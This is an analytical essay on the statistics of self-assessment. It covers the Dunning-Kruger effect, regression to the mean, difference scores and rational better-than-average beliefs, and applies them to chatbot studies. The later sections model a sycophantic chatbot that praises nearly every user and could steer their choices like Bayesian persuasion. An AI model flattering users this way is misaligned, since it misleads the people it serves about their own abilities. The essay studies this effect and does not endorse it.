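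Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues (2008) responded for Dunning and Kruger's side in *Why the unskilled are unaware*. According to Feld and colleagues, this paper regressed overestimation on the score from the same test and then divided the slope by the test's reliability. This division makes the artifact worse. If skill and overconfidence are unrelated and the reliability is 0.7, the uncorrected slope is −0.3, and dividing it by 0.7 gives −0.43, which is further from the true value of zero. Dividing by the reliability would have worked for the slope of self-estimates on test scores, which is 0.7 in this example and becomes 1 after correction, the correct value when people know their true scores.

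Feld and colleagues used a second measure in a way that corrects for luck in both. Four weeks before an exam, economics students at Maastricht University predicted their grades on a scale from 0 to 10, and those who came within 0.25 of a point entered a lottery for a €20 voucher. The 67 students in the final sample predicted 7.07 on average and got 6.45. The researchers then used each student's average grade from the first year, G, to calculate

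slope = Cov(gap, G) ÷ Cov(exam grade, G).

Cov is covariance, a measure of how much two quantities vary together. Luck on the exam affects both the gap and the exam grade, but it should be unrelated to grades from at least eight months earlier, so it drops out of both covariances.

Correcting for luck changed the slope from −0.77 to −0.60, with a standard error of 0.07, so most of the effect remained. The fitted line implies that a student near the bottom of the class in skill, with an expected grade of 4.49, would overestimate by about 1.8 points, while one near the top, with an expected grade of 7.83, would underestimate by 0.2. Feld and colleagues considered whether good luck in the first year might have made some students overconfident. If so, the true relationship would be stronger than −0.60.

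This is good evidence that weak students overestimated their grades more than strong ones did, at least in one course. It is not evidence that they had less insight. In general,

slope of the gap = (correlation × spread of estimates ÷ spread of scores) − 1.

The students' predictions had a standard deviation of 0.86, compared with 2.01 for their grades. Even if the students had ranked themselves in perfect order, such a narrow spread of predictions would have given a slope of 0.86 ÷ 2.01 − 1 = −0.57. Students of every level may have been reluctant to predict an extreme grade, which can be a sensible response to uncertainty.

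One of Kruger and Dunning's results avoids the problem of luck. They randomly assigned some people to training, which made them more competent and reduced overestimation among the low performers. Regression should have affected trained and untrained low performers equally because, with random assignment, both groups had been equally unlucky on average. The result supports the idea that lacking a skill makes it harder to see one's mistakes, but it doesn't show how much of the 56-point gap comes from this difficulty.

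People who estimate their performance after an exam know about some of their luck, such as whether they revised the right topics, and can allow for it. Feld and colleagues conclude that this probably makes the artifact smaller, but it doesn't disappear, because people still don't know which of their guesses were right. Most of the AI experiments also ask for an estimate after the task.

### Whether weak performers know less about themselves

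If weak performers have worse insight, their self-estimates should be more erratic than those of strong performers, or should respond less to real differences in skill. Regression to the mean alone predicts neither, because it produces a straight line with the same scatter at every level of ability.

In 2020, Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski looked for both signs in a sample of the general public. They used the Glejser test to check whether people's distance from the line depends on their score, and a quadratic regression to check whether the line curves. They found much less evidence for the Dunning-Kruger effect than the usual plot by quartile suggests, and concluded that people mispredicted their intelligence about equally at every level of ability.

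Hiller (2023), in *Comment on Gignac and Zajenkowski*, attributes the even scatter to how the researchers converted people's answers. People had rated their intelligence on a scale up to 25, and the researchers turned the ratings into IQ points, so that 20 out of 25 became an IQ of 135. Someone with an IQ of 120 who chose 20 because it sounded like "fairly clever" would count as overestimating by 15 points, but might have been exactly right under a different conversion. The objection is serious because testing whose errors are larger requires both measures to be in the same units. Asking people how many questions they got right avoids the conversion.

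*Skill and self-knowledge* took that more direct approach, using a reasoning test and measuring how well people's confidence tracked the accuracy of their answers. It was a registered report, so a journal reviewed the plan before the results were known. It found that metacognitive efficiency, the quality of people's self-monitoring given how well they could do the task, was unrelated to performance. Poor performers were also appropriately less confident than good ones. However, Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths replicated two of the original studies with about 4,000 people and concluded in 2021 that low performers were less sensitive to evidence about how they had done.

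More recent studies have not settled the matter. *No strong support for a Dunning–Kruger effect in creativity* reports the result its title states. Dolan (2025), in *Study finds little evidence of the Dunning-Kruger effect in political knowledge*, describes research in which people who knew little about politics generally admitted it.

Dawson and de Meza (2026), in *Talking the talk, not walking the walk*, go further and argue that overconfidence is a signal of ability. In their account, overconfidence is less risky for able people because high self-belief leads them into fewer harmful decisions. According to the University of Bath's *New research turns the Dunning-Kruger effect on its head*, they reanalysed large replication datasets covering thousands of people, allowing for randomness in both scores and predictions, and found that the most able were the most overconfident.

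Correcting the scores for luck would not reverse the effect in every dataset. In Feld and colleagues' sample, predictions rose by 0.23 of a point for each point on the exam. Dividing this figure by the exam's reliability gives the rise for each point of skill. Overconfidence grows with skill only if that rise exceeds 1, which requires a reliability below 0.23. The two slopes imply that the reliability was about 0.58. The reversal may hold for the tests that Dawson and de Meza analysed, but probably not in general.

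Researchers learn very little from dividing chatbot users into quarters by score and finding that the bottom quarter overestimates most, because the same pattern appears whether users have perfect self-knowledge or none.

### Running out of scale

A person who scores 0 out of 100 can't underestimate their score, and a person who scores 100 can't overestimate it. In *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, Magnus and Peresetsky (2021) argue that these limits alone produce the Dunning-Kruger effect. Their data came from 665 students at a college in Moscow, who predicted their grade halfway through a statistics exam and earned a bonus point if they came within three points. Their model treats each prediction as the actual grade plus random noise, with special rules for predictions that would fall below 0 or above 100. They report a near-perfect fit and conclude that no psychological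 explanation is needed.

The size of the noise casts doubt on this conclusion. In the simplest version of the model, the noise has an estimated standard deviation of 12.5 points. A student with a grade of 20 would then hit the bottom of the scale only about 5 per cent of the time, which would raise the average prediction by 0.3 of a point. A version with softer limits came close to the data for weak students but not for strong ones. To match the average prediction at every grade, Magnus and Peresetsky had to raise the noise in their final model to 29.6 points, more than twice the 13-point standard deviation of the actual differences between predictions and grades.

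Scale limits matter when scores are close to them, as they were for the best AI users in Fernandes and colleagues' experiment. A test on which nearly everyone scores between 30 and 70 per cent largely avoids this problem.

### When AI makes people more alike

AI help can change the relation between estimates and scores without changing anyone's self-knowledge. For example, a weak, an average and a strong reasoner might have true scores of 6, 10 and 14 on a 20-question test, which become 12, 13 and 14 with a chatbot's help. All three know exactly what score to expect with and without help.

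Without AI, the three reasoners' estimates rise by one point for every point of unaided skill. With AI, they rise by only a quarter of a point. The slope is lower because the chatbot helps the weak reasoner most, and all three are still perfectly calibrated.

Now plot the estimates against the scores they actually get, as most studies do. If luck has a standard deviation of two questions, its variance is 4. The variance of the true scores is 10.67 without AI and 0.67 with it, so the slopes are

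without AI: 10.67 ÷ (10.67 + 4) = 0.73

with AI: 0.67 ÷ (0.67 + 4) = 0.14.

With AI, differences between scores are mostly luck. If a researcher groups people by these scores, low scorers will therefore appear to overestimate themselves and high scorers to underestimate themselves, more than they would without AI, and AI will seem to strengthen the Dunning-Kruger effect. A researcher who grouped the same people by unaided skill would find no overestimation in any group, so AI would seem to eliminate the effect.

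Something like this probably happened in Fernandes and colleagues' Study 2, where AI users' scores were more alike. If all the questions were equally hard for a given person, the variance due to luck would be 20p(1 − p), where p is the share of right answers. That comes to about 4.5 out of a total variance of 6.0 with AI, and 5.0 out of 12.9 without it, implying reliabilities of roughly 0.25 and 0.61. Both figures are low estimates, because real questions differ in difficulty. The figure for AI users could be much too low, since luck affects scores less if the model always fails the same questions. Even so, the difference between the two groups' curves is hard to interpret without a separate test of what each person can do alone.

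### What a difference score hides

Overestimation is a difference score, the estimate minus the actual score. When a study finds that overestimation is associated with some other behaviour, the association may come entirely from the actual score.

*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) reports a result of this kind. In the study, 249 people worked through two batches of six logic problems. They answered each problem alone, saw an AI system's advice and then gave a final answer. The advice was right on four problems in each batch. After each batch, participants estimated how many of their final answers were correct. Those who overestimated agreed with the AI on 59 per cent of the first batch, compared with 69 per cent for those who estimated exactly. The paper concludes that people who overestimate themselves rely too little on AI.

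The influence could easily run the other way, from ignoring advice to being classed as an overestimator. Two people might both expect to get four problems right. One follows the AI's advice every time, gets four right and counts as accurate. The other ignores it, gets three right and counts as overestimating. They have the same opinion of themselves, and the second is classed as an overestimator only because ignoring good advice lowered their score.

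Jeffrey Edwards, an organisational psychologist, has long argued for replacing difference scores with their components. For a study like this one, the researcher would fit

reliance on AI = a + b × estimate + c × score.

Using the difference score forces c to equal −b, whatever the data show. In 2018 Sarah Humberg and colleagues turned this constraint into a test for claims about self-enhancement. If overrating oneself reduces reliance, b should be negative and c positive. If b is close to zero, reliance does not depend on self-assessment. The score in the equation must also be measured before the advice, or reliance will affect both sides. In the study by He and colleagues, participants gave an unaided answer to every problem, so such a score exists.

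In the same paper, He and colleagues correlate changes in overestimation with changes in accuracy between the two batches. Among people who initially overestimated themselves, the correlation was −0.77, and they write that better self-assessment "accounted for 59.3%" of the improvement in accuracy. But both changes are calculated from the actual scores. If changes in people's estimates and scores were unrelated but varied by similar amounts, the correlation would still be about −1 ÷ √2, or −0.71, and self-assessment would seem to account for half of the improvement.

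### A tutorial that seemed to improve calibration

The main remedy in He and colleagues' study was a tutorial. Between the two batches, everyone worked on four more problems. A randomly chosen half also saw the right answers and an explanation of why any wrong choice they made was wrong. In this tutorial group, the average absolute error in people's estimates fell from 1.67 problems in the first batch to 1.14 in the second, a highly significant drop. He and colleagues call the tutorial "highly effective" in calibrating self-assessment.

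These averages cover only 87 of the 124 people who received the tutorial, because He et al. left out the 37 who had estimated their first score exactly. The other 87 had all been wrong by at least one problem, and a score out of six depends heavily on luck. For someone who gets 57 per cent of such problems right, the average in this study, luck alone gives the score a standard deviation of about 1.2 problems. Many of the 87 would therefore have estimated their second score more accurately even without the tutorial.

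How much closer can be estimated from the published figures. Including the 37 people with no error, the average error in the first batch was

1.67 × 87 ÷ 124 = 1.17.

If the tutorial had no effect and a person's error in one batch did not predict their error in the next, the 87 people should have had an average error of about 1.17 in the second batch, since the order of the batches was random. Their actual average was 1.14, so regression to the mean could account for nearly all of the improvement.

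Regression to the mean may account for less of the fall, because some people are probably consistently worse at estimating than others. If errors in the two batches correlated at 0.3, the expected average error without a tutorial would be about 1.32, and the tutorial would account for 0.18 of the 0.53-point fall. Comparing the tutorial group with people in the control group who also misjudged their first score, including 51 who had overestimated it, would test this. Those people worked on the same extra problems without feedback and answered the same question after the second batch, but He and colleagues do not report how their errors changed.

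Accuracy changed as regression to the mean predicts. It fell from 73 per cent to 55 among people who had underestimated themselves, and rose from 46 per cent to 51 among those who had overestimated themselves. People who score higher than they expected have often been lucky, and the underestimators' accuracy returned to about the average for the whole study. He and colleagues took the fall as a sign that the tutorial can harm people who underestimate themselves, perhaps by making them feel superior to the AI. But when they compared everyone who had the tutorial with everyone who did not, they found no significant effect on accuracy in the second batch. A simpler explanation is that the tutorial had little effect on either group, though He and colleagues suggest that benefits for one cancelled out harm to the other.

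Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed the data and reproduced the fall from 1.67 to 1.14, again only among tutorial users who had misjudged their first score. Liu did use the control group to study performance on problems where the AI's advice was wrong. The tutorial changed accuracy on those problems by −1.4 percentage points (95 per cent interval −8.9 to 6.0). Liu concluded that calibration can improve while performance stays the same. If the improvement in calibration was mostly regression to the mean, neither calibration nor performance changed much, and the study is not evidence that one can change without the other.

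The dataset is public, so anyone could run the missing comparison. The easiest version, which needs no selection, compares the average error in the second batch for all 124 people who had the tutorial with that for all 125 who did not.

### The proposal of "metacognitive decoupling"

Koch has since used some of these results as evidence for a broader theory called "AI-mediated metacognitive decoupling", and rejects the popular idea that AI makes the Dunning-Kruger effect steeper. Koch argues that AI separates the quality of a person's output, their understanding, their self-assessed ability and their calibration, which usually go together. In this account, output improves much more than understanding, self-assessment rises with output, and calibration gets worse or does not improve.

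The gap between output and understanding has the best support. Koch describes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand students. Those who practised with a basic GPT-4 tutor did 48 per cent better during the sessions but 17 per cent worse than the control group on a later test without AI. Regression to the mean is not a plausible explanation, because the comparison includes a control group and doesn't depend on selecting students with extreme scores. However, these figures measure performance, not students' self-assessments.

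The claim about self-assessment has weaker support. In Fernandes and colleagues' Study 2, AI users' estimates exceeded the control group's by about as much as their scores did, which is expected when people estimate a score they earned jointly with the AI. Decoupling would also require people to rate their own ability more highly, and there was no sign of that in Study 1.

If a theory predicts that calibration will either worsen or stay the same, a finding of no effect counts as a success. Only an improvement could contradict it, and by squared error the AI users in Study 2 did judge their own scores more accurately than the control group did. Koch also predicts that AI will often increase output more than calibration accuracy. This is hard to test because the two have no common unit, so three more correct answers can't be compared directly with a five-point fall in calibration error.

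Koch treats the flatter relation between competence and confidence as the most important sign of decoupling, and attributes it to weak users drawing confidence from high-quality output. The three reasoners with perfect self-knowledge show the same flattening. Koch also cites He and colleagues for the claim that people who overestimate themselves rely too little on AI, a claim based on the difference score.

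Koch describes the paper as a conceptual synthesis and acknowledges that the direct evidence is narrow. The claim about output and understanding seems right, at least for students who use a chatbot that gives them the answers. The claim about self-assessment could be tested by randomly assigning people to practise with or without AI. It would gain support if people's estimates of what they could do alone rose by more than their unaided scores did, and this gap was larger in the AI group.

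## When rating oneself above average is rational

One could argue that most of this measurement is unnecessary because people already think they are better than average, so anything that raises their self-ratings further must make them less accurate. The premise seems well supported. In a survey Ola Svenson published in 1981, 82.5 per cent of American drivers placed themselves in the top 30 per cent for skill. *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance* (Protte, 2025) quotes two researchers who called overconfidence perhaps the "most robust finding in the psychology of judgment".

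Most people can rate themselves better than average without anyone having reasoned badly. Benoît and Dubra (2011) argue in *Apparent Overconfidence* that such ratings are consistent with perfect Bayesian updating, so they cannot show overconfidence on their own.

### Drivers who have not crashed

Benoît, Dubra and Moore (2013) give an example in *Does the Better-Than-Average Effect Show That People Are Overconfident?* A third of drivers have low skill, a third medium and a third high, and their chances of causing an accident in a given period are 4/5, 2/5 and 0. Drivers know these figures but not their own skill. After one period, each driver has learned only whether they caused an accident.

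| Skill | Share of all drivers | Chance of no accident | Share of accident-free drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1/3 | 1/5 | 1/9 |
| Medium | 1/3 | 3/5 | 3/9 |
| High | 1/3 | 1 | 5/9 |

Sixty per cent of drivers avoid an accident, and each of them can rationally put the chance of being in the top third at about 56 per cent. So all of them should say yes if a researcher asks whether they drive better than average, including the one in nine who are bad drivers but got lucky and have no way of knowing it.

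The example also works without a group of perfect drivers. If the three groups' chances of an accident are 47/80, 9/16 and 1/20, then 60 per cent of drivers again avoid one, and each of them can put their chance of being in the top third at 53 per cent.

Most people can rationally rate themselves above average only if most of them have passed some test of the skill. *Overconfidence is a Social Signaling Bias* (Burks, Carpenter and colleagues, 2010) describes a population in which 40 per cent are good at something and always pass a test of it, while the rest pass half the time. Seventy per cent pass, and each of them is more likely than not to be good, so 70 per cent rationally place themselves in the top 40 per cent. If the test is so hard that half the good people and all the others fail, only 20 per cent will place themselves there. Getting home without a crash is an easy test, which may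 be why so many drivers rate themselves above average in surveys.

### Why the average still has to be right

The drivers' beliefs are accurate on average. Sixty per cent of them think they have a 5/9 chance of being in the top third. The other 40 per cent think they have no chance, because they have caused accidents and highly skilled drivers never do. The average chance is 0.6 × 5/9 = 1/3, which is the share of drivers who are in the top third.

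The same is true of percentiles. If every driver counts as being in the middle of their third, the true percentiles are 16.7, 50 and 83.3. An accident-free driver should then expect to be at 64.8, and a driver who has had an accident at 27.8. The average is

0.6 × 64.8 + 0.4 × 27.8 = 50.

If people start from the true distribution of skill and update correctly, their overestimates and underestimates cancel out, so their mean expected percentile is 50. Correct updating can therefore explain why 58 per cent of a group call themselves better than the median, but not why a group's mean expected percentile is 58.

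Benoît and colleagues also work out how large such a majority can be. Suppose a share x of people each believe that they have at least a probability q of being in the top y of the population, where q is larger than y. A rational population could hold these beliefs only if

qx ≤ y.

Almost everybody can rationally believe that they are just over 50 per cent likely to be in the top half. If Svenson's drivers meant that they were at least 50 per cent likely to be in the top 30 per cent, too many of them said so for all to be rational, because the limit is 0.3 ÷ 0.5, or 60 per cent. But nobody knows whether they meant that. Benoît and colleagues describe a man who gives himself a 45 per cent chance of having an IQ of 80, a 45 per cent chance of 110 and a 10 per cent chance of 115. He is probably above the median of 100, but his expected IQ is 97, so he could honestly rate himself above or below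 average, depending on which measure he used.

Percentile questions can be ambiguous in the same way. If the drivers reported the middle of their most likely third, the accident-free ones would say 83.3 and the others 16.7, for an average of 56.7. A researcher would record an average bias of nearly seven points even though the drivers had made no mistakes. It is safer to ask people for the probability that they are in each part of the ranking and calculate the expected percentile from their answers.

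The driver example also shows that higher self-ratings need not be less accurate. Before anyone had driven, everyone expected to be at the 50th percentile and had no reason to expect more. One period later, 60 per cent justifiably thought they were better than average, and the mean squared error of the drivers' expected percentiles had fallen from 741 to 412.

### The questions in the chatbot studies

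The better-than-average ratings that Rathje and colleagues collected do not measure how likely participants think they are to beat the median, or what percentile they expect to be in. A high average rating before the conversation would therefore not prove that participants already overrated themselves.

The better-than-average effect is even less relevant to the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. Their participants rated how right they were in a dispute, and a person can be right in a dispute without being better than other people at anything.

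Batista and Griffiths asked people how likely their own hypotheses about a number rule were to be correct, which is closer to a question that can expose an error. If the answers are probabilities, average confidence should equal the share of hypotheses that are correct, and any gap is a bias.

### Hard quizzes and easy ones

Whether people overrate themselves also depends on the task. In Moore and Healy's trivia experiment, participants overestimated their scores on hard quizzes but ranked themselves too low relative to others. On easy quizzes, they underestimated their scores but ranked themselves too high. Moore and Healy explain this by supposing that people know little about their own scores and even less about other people's.

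In their model, a person's score is S + L, where S is the average score on the quiz and L is how far that person is above or below it. After the quiz the person has only a gut feeling, S + L + E, where E is error. A sensible estimate falls between this feeling and what the person expected beforehand. If the three parts have variances v(S), v(L) and v(E), the weight on the earlier expectation should be

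for one's own score: v(E) ÷ [v(S) + v(L) + v(E)]

for someone else's score: [v(L) + v(E)] ÷ [v(S) + v(L) + v(E)].

(The published article prints the second weight for one's own score, apparently by mistake, but the argument works either way.) The second weight is larger because a person's gut feeling partly reflects their own skill and luck, which are not evidence about anybody else's.

Suppose everyone expects an average of 5 out of 10, and the variances are 4, 2 and 2. The weights are then 0.25 for oneself and 0.5 for others.

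| | Everyone's actual score | Estimate of own score | Estimate of others' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy quiz | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Hard quiz | 1 | 2 | 3 |

After the easy quiz, people underestimate their own score by a point but still think they scored a point higher than others. After the hard one, they overestimate their score by a point and think they scored a point lower than others. Moore and Healy don't believe that people are perfect Bayesians, but the errors go in the same directions as long as people's estimates fall somewhere between what they expected and the evidence, and move further toward the evidence for themselves than for others.

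The experiment fits this account well. Before the quizzes, participants predicted an average score of 5.36 both for themselves and for a randomly chosen other person, so they did not start out thinking they were better. Afterwards they overplaced themselves by 0.48 of a point on easy quizzes and underplaced themselves by 1.36 on hard ones. Their earlier expectations also influenced their estimates of other people's scores (regression weight 0.28) more than their estimates of their own (0.08). Moore and Healy mention another study in which students gave themselves, on average, a 6 per cent chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon, when the average should have been about 50 per cent.

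The model doesn't explain why participants were too sure of their estimates at every level of difficulty. Their ranges, in which they were about 90 per cent confident, contained the actual score only 73 per cent of the time. Grieco and Hogarth tested the model in four further experiments, and it successfully predicted people's estimates of their own scores. For placement, however, they found no overconfidence even on easy tasks, and extreme underconfidence when people had several alternatives to choose from.

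If the model is even roughly right, it complicates the rule about averages. Everybody in the table reasons correctly, yet after the easy quiz they all think they did better than the others. Their beliefs would average out only across all the quizzes they might have faced, and an experiment usually has one. A mean expected percentile of 58 could therefore mean that participants didn't realise how easy the test was for everyone. Telling participants beforehand how other people scored removes much of this problem, and Benoît and colleagues did so in their experiments.

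### How a prior pulls estimates together

Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths, in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, look more closely at where the gut feeling comes from. In their model, a person starts with a prior belief about their ability, θ, and about the difficulty of each question, β. The chance of answering correctly is

p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − β)),

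so someone whose ability equals the difficulty gets half the questions right. (The full model also allows for lucky guesses.) People don't know for certain which answers were right, so the model includes an error rate, ε, the chance of being wrong about any one of them. The probability that a person believes an answer is right is then

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p).

The person finally uses Bayes' rule to combine these impressions with the prior, and turns the result into an estimated score.

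Suppose a student thinks they are equally likely to be strong, and get 70 per cent of questions right, or weak, and get 30 per cent right. They answer one question and feel that they got it right. If that feeling is never wrong, the probability that they are strong rises from 50 to 70 per cent. If the feeling is wrong 40 per cent of the time, the probability rises to 54 per cent. If it is wrong half the time, the probability stays at 50 per cent, because the feeling is no better than a coin toss.

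People's estimates of their own performance shrink towards their prior, and they shrink more when people are worse at judging their answers. Weak performers overestimate themselves and strong ones underestimate themselves, even if everyone misjudges their answers at the same rate. A more optimistic prior raises all the estimates and, combined with a high error rate, produces the Dunning-Kruger graph. This shrinkage happens in people's beliefs, unlike regression to the mean, which happens in their scores.

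Jansen and colleagues compared this version with one in which weak performers are worse at judging their own answers, so ε falls steadily as the score rises. They recruited people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk and gave them 20 grammar or logic questions based on Kruger and Dunning's originals.

| | Grammar | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 3,515 | 3,543 |
| Average score | 10.17 | 9.45 |
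| Average estimated score | 12.49 | 10.86 |
| Average estimated percentile | 58.5 | 52.4 |
| Fitted ε, if equal for everyone | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Fitted ε for a score of 0, if it varies | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Fitted ε for a score of 20, if it varies | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The version with a varying error rate fitted better in both studies. It implies that estimates respond less to differences in score among weak performers than among strong ones, so a curve should fit the relationship between estimates and scores better than a straight line. In both studies, the curve did fit significantly better. In the logic study, the fitted error rate for the weakest performers was 0.5, as if they had no idea which of their answers were right.

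Letting the error rate vary improved the model only slightly, reducing its squared prediction errors by 1.0 per cent for grammar and 1.6 per cent for logic. An earlier conference paper, *Modeling the Dunning-Kruger Effect*, found only weak support for a link between performance and self-monitoring. Jansen and colleagues planned for about 4,000 people per study because the link might not have shown up in smaller samples. Luck may also explain part of the bend. With five options per question, someone who knows nothing will average four out of 20 and won't be able to tell whether they scored two or six. Low scorers' estimates would then hardly follow their scores, even if they monitored themselves as well as possible.

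Most of the pattern comes from the prior and from everyone's poor judgment of their own answers. But Jansen and colleagues use "rational" in a weaker sense than Benoît and Dubra do. They count an estimate as rational if it follows from a person's beliefs, whether or not those beliefs are accurate, while Benoît and Dubra require people to start from the true distribution of ability. Someone who has always assumed that they are brilliant, and updates correctly from there, is rational only in Jansen and colleagues' sense.

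The grammar group may have had a prior of this kind. If people were reporting expected percentiles and knew how hard the test was for others, their average percentile estimate of 58.5 is too high for a population that is rational in the stricter sense. They rated the test as harder for other participants (6.16 out of 10) than for themselves (5.57), as one would expect from people who underrate the competition. Jansen and colleagues offered no bonus for accurate estimates, so some participants may have been careless.

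### Overconfidence that the rational account can't explain

Other researchers have designed tests that a rational population should pass. In *True Overconfidence*, Merkle and Weber (2011) asked people how likely they thought they were to be at each possible position in the population, which avoids having to guess what a single answer means. They found considerable overplacement, both on average and in individuals, and attributed it to a psychological bias.

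Burks and colleagues gave IQ and numeracy tests to trainee truck drivers in the American Midwest, 1,016 of whom took the IQ test. For each test, the trainees named the fifth of their group they expected to score in and earned $2 if they were right. If people reason correctly and name their most likely fifth, those who choose the middle fifth should come from it more often than from any other. But on the numeracy test, only 18 per cent of trainees in the middle fifth chose it, compared with 40 per cent of those in the bottom fifth and 27 per cent of those in the second-lowest. In a rational population, departures as large as those observed would have a probability of only 0.005 for the IQ test and 0.001 for the numeracy test.

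Among trainees who scored above the median for social dominance, a personality trait, 55 per cent thought they were in the top fifth for IQ, compared with 33 per cent of the rest. In each group, 20 per cent actually were. Burks and colleagues conclude that overconfidence arises mostly when people communicate their abilities to others. If so, some people may rate themselves higher in their answers than they do privately.

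Benoît and colleagues ran two experiments with money at stake. In the first, 129 people chose between betting $10 on their quiz score and betting it on a random draw. Seventy-four per cent preferred betting that they would finish in the top half to a draw with a 50 per cent chance of winning. That is within the rational limit, although it looks like overconfidence. Many of them were not very sure of themselves, since 22 per cent switched to the draw when its odds improved to 60 per cent. Fifty-two per cent of participants bet on finishing in the top 30 per cent, which was also within the rational limit of 60 per cent. But if they were rational, at least half of them should have finished there, and only a third did. The chance of a rational population doing this badly was below 1 per cent.

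The second experiment asked 74 people to state their chance of finishing in the top half. The average should have been 50 per cent, or just under 52 after rounding, and it was 67. Most of the excess came from people who had done moderately well on a five-question practice quiz:

| Practice score | People | Average stated chance | Share who finished in the top half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14 | 68% | 36% |
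| 4 | 22 | 69% | 41% |
| 5 | 31 | 71% | 71% |

People with a perfect practice score were right about their chances on average. Those who missed one or two questions were nearly as confident and far too optimistic. They may have taken four out of five as a sign of talent, when it was an average score on the practice quiz.

Benoît and colleagues point out weaknesses in their own evidence. Exaggerating cost participants little, as overstating their chance by 30 points in the second experiment lost them less than 54 cents on average. They may also have misunderstood what the quiz tested, or have liked betting on themselves. Benoît, Dubra and Romagnoli (2022), in *Belief Elicitation When More than Money Matters*, later measured the liking for betting on oneself. Under the same type of payment rule, people reported beliefs 18 per cent higher than their true ones to have more control over the outcome,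 and non-monetary motives accounted for 68 per cent of what would normally count as overconfidence. If that share also applied to the earlier experiment, five or six of its 17 excess points would remain.

Protte's replication of a 2005 study by Hoelzl and Rustichini supports the same conclusion. Participants voted on whether to award a bonus to the top half of test-takers or by lottery. In the original study, most people who faced a hard test for real money chose the lottery. In Protte's version, nearly three-quarters chose the test, and one reason they gave was that they wanted control. Even without that motive, the vote would not prove overconfidence, because three-quarters of a population can rationally think they have at least an even chance of finishing in the top half.

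Some overplacement probably remains after accounting for all these objections, at least on easy quizzes, but it is smaller than it appears in the raw figures. Benoît and colleagues name two well-designed tests that found none, one of them by Moore and Healy.

### When a further rise does make things worse

Suppose a study has measured a group's average bias properly and found it to be b points. If something then adds d points to everyone's self-assessment, mean squared error changes by

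2bd + d².

When b is positive, any such rise increases the error, and the argument that people already overrate themselves is correct. If the grammar group's 58.5 reflected a true bias of 8.5 points, another eight points would add 200 to the mean squared error. When b is negative, a rise reduces the error as long as it is less than twice the original underestimate. Students facing the quiz on Amazonian plants placed themselves about 44 points too low, so adding eight points to their estimates would have reduced the mean squared error by about 640.

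The formula assumes that everyone's self-assessment rises equally. If only people who underrate themselves raise their ratings, the error can fall even in a group whose average is too high. The value of b also has to be measured for the same trait, with the same question and in similar people, so it cannot be taken from a survey of drivers.

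## What a rational user should conclude from a chatbot's praise

Take a large group of people whose bias really is zero. Each thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that they write better than the median user, and half of them do. They all show a page of their writing to a chatbot, which praises 95 per cent of the users above the median and 90 per cent of those below it. To see how far praise should move them, it is easiest to put Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

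odds after praise = odds before × (praise rate above the median ÷ praise rate below it).

A user who sees a 50 per cent chance of being above the median starts with odds of 1. If the chatbot praises 95 per cent of users above the median and 90 per cent of those below it, a praised user who knows these rates should multiply the odds by 95 ÷ 90. This gives odds of 1.06, or a 51 per cent chance. A user who believes the rates are 90 and 30 per cent multiplies the odds by 3 and moves to 75 per cent.

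Users who get no praise should lower their estimates. Ten per cent of the weaker writers get no praise, compared with only 5 per cent of the stronger ones, so for users who know these rates, getting no praise is much stronger evidence than getting praise.

| | Knows the rates | Believes they are 90% and 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate after praise (92.5% of users) | 51.4% | 75% |
| Estimate after no praise (7.5% of users) | 33.3% | 12.5% |
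| Average estimate, all users | 50% | 70.3% |
| Mean squared error | 0.248 | 0.303 |

The squared errors are calculated by counting a writer above the median as 1 and a writer below it as 0. The error before the chat was 0.25, so the informed users became slightly more accurate and the misinformed users became clearly less accurate. The misinformed users' estimates also hardly differ between good and bad writers, averaging 72 per cent for those above the median and 69 per cent for those below it.

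The misinformed users calculated correctly. They expected the chatbot to praise 60 per cent of people, and if it had, their average self-assessment would have stayed at 0.6 × 75 + 0.4 × 12.5 = 50. The average rose because the chatbot praised more people than they expected.

### Why an informed group's average stays put

Write A for "above the median" and s for the reply a user gets, whether praise or not. By Bayes' rule, the user's new belief is

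P(A | s) = P(s | A) × P(A) ÷ P(s).

To find the average belief after the chat, multiply the belief that follows each reply by the share of users who get that reply, and add up the results. If users understand the chatbot, this share is the same P(s) that Bayes' rule divides by, and the two cancel:

Σ P(s) × P(A | s) = Σ P(s | A) × P(A) = P(A).

The last step holds because every above-median user gets one reply or another, so the probabilities P(s | A) add up to one.

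If people understand how the feedback is produced and start out unbiased, feedback cannot shift their average belief in a predictable direction, whether the chatbot tends to praise or criticise. But this average covers everyone who had the conversation. A researcher who looked only at users who got praise would find an average belief of 51.4 per cent.

If a group starts out biased, its average can move predictably even when everyone understands the chatbot. Say that everybody starts at p, while the true share above the median is m. After the chat, the users above the median hold an average belief of a, and those below it an average of c, so the overall average is ma + (1 − m)c. If the true share had been p, the rule says that this average would have come to p. Subtracting one from the other gives

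average shift = (m − p) × (a − c).

Overconfident groups should therefore lower their average self-assessment and underconfident groups should raise theirs, by an amount that depends on how well the feedback separates strong users from weak ones. Suppose everyone starts out believing they have a 40 per cent chance of being a strong user, when 50 per cent of them are. If they know how often the chatbot praises each group, one that praises 90 per cent of strong users and 30 per cent of weak ones will raise their average estimate to 43.5 per cent. A chatbot that praises 95 and 90 per cent will raise it only to 40.1. Users whose estimates rise a lot after nearly indiscriminate praise therefore can't be making informed use of it, even if they underrated themselves, although the rise may still bring them closer to the truth.

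The rule concerns average probabilities, not yes-or-no answers, so the 92.5 per cent of informed users who get praise can all rightly say that they are probably above the median, as Benoît and Dubra's accident-free drivers can. Chandra and colleagues compare sycophancy to "Bayesian persuasion", an economics result in which a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy. If people enter a writing competition whenever they think they are probably above average, a chatbot could fill the competition without biasing anyone's beliefs.

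### What a difference between two groups proves

An experiment usually has two groups, one with a sycophantic chatbot and one with a neutral one. If researchers assign people at random, and the conversation doesn't change anybody's ability, both groups have the same average true score, T, apart from chance. Call their average self-estimates M₁ and M₂. Then

bias₁ − bias₂ = (M₁ − T) − (M₂ − T) = M₁ − M₂.

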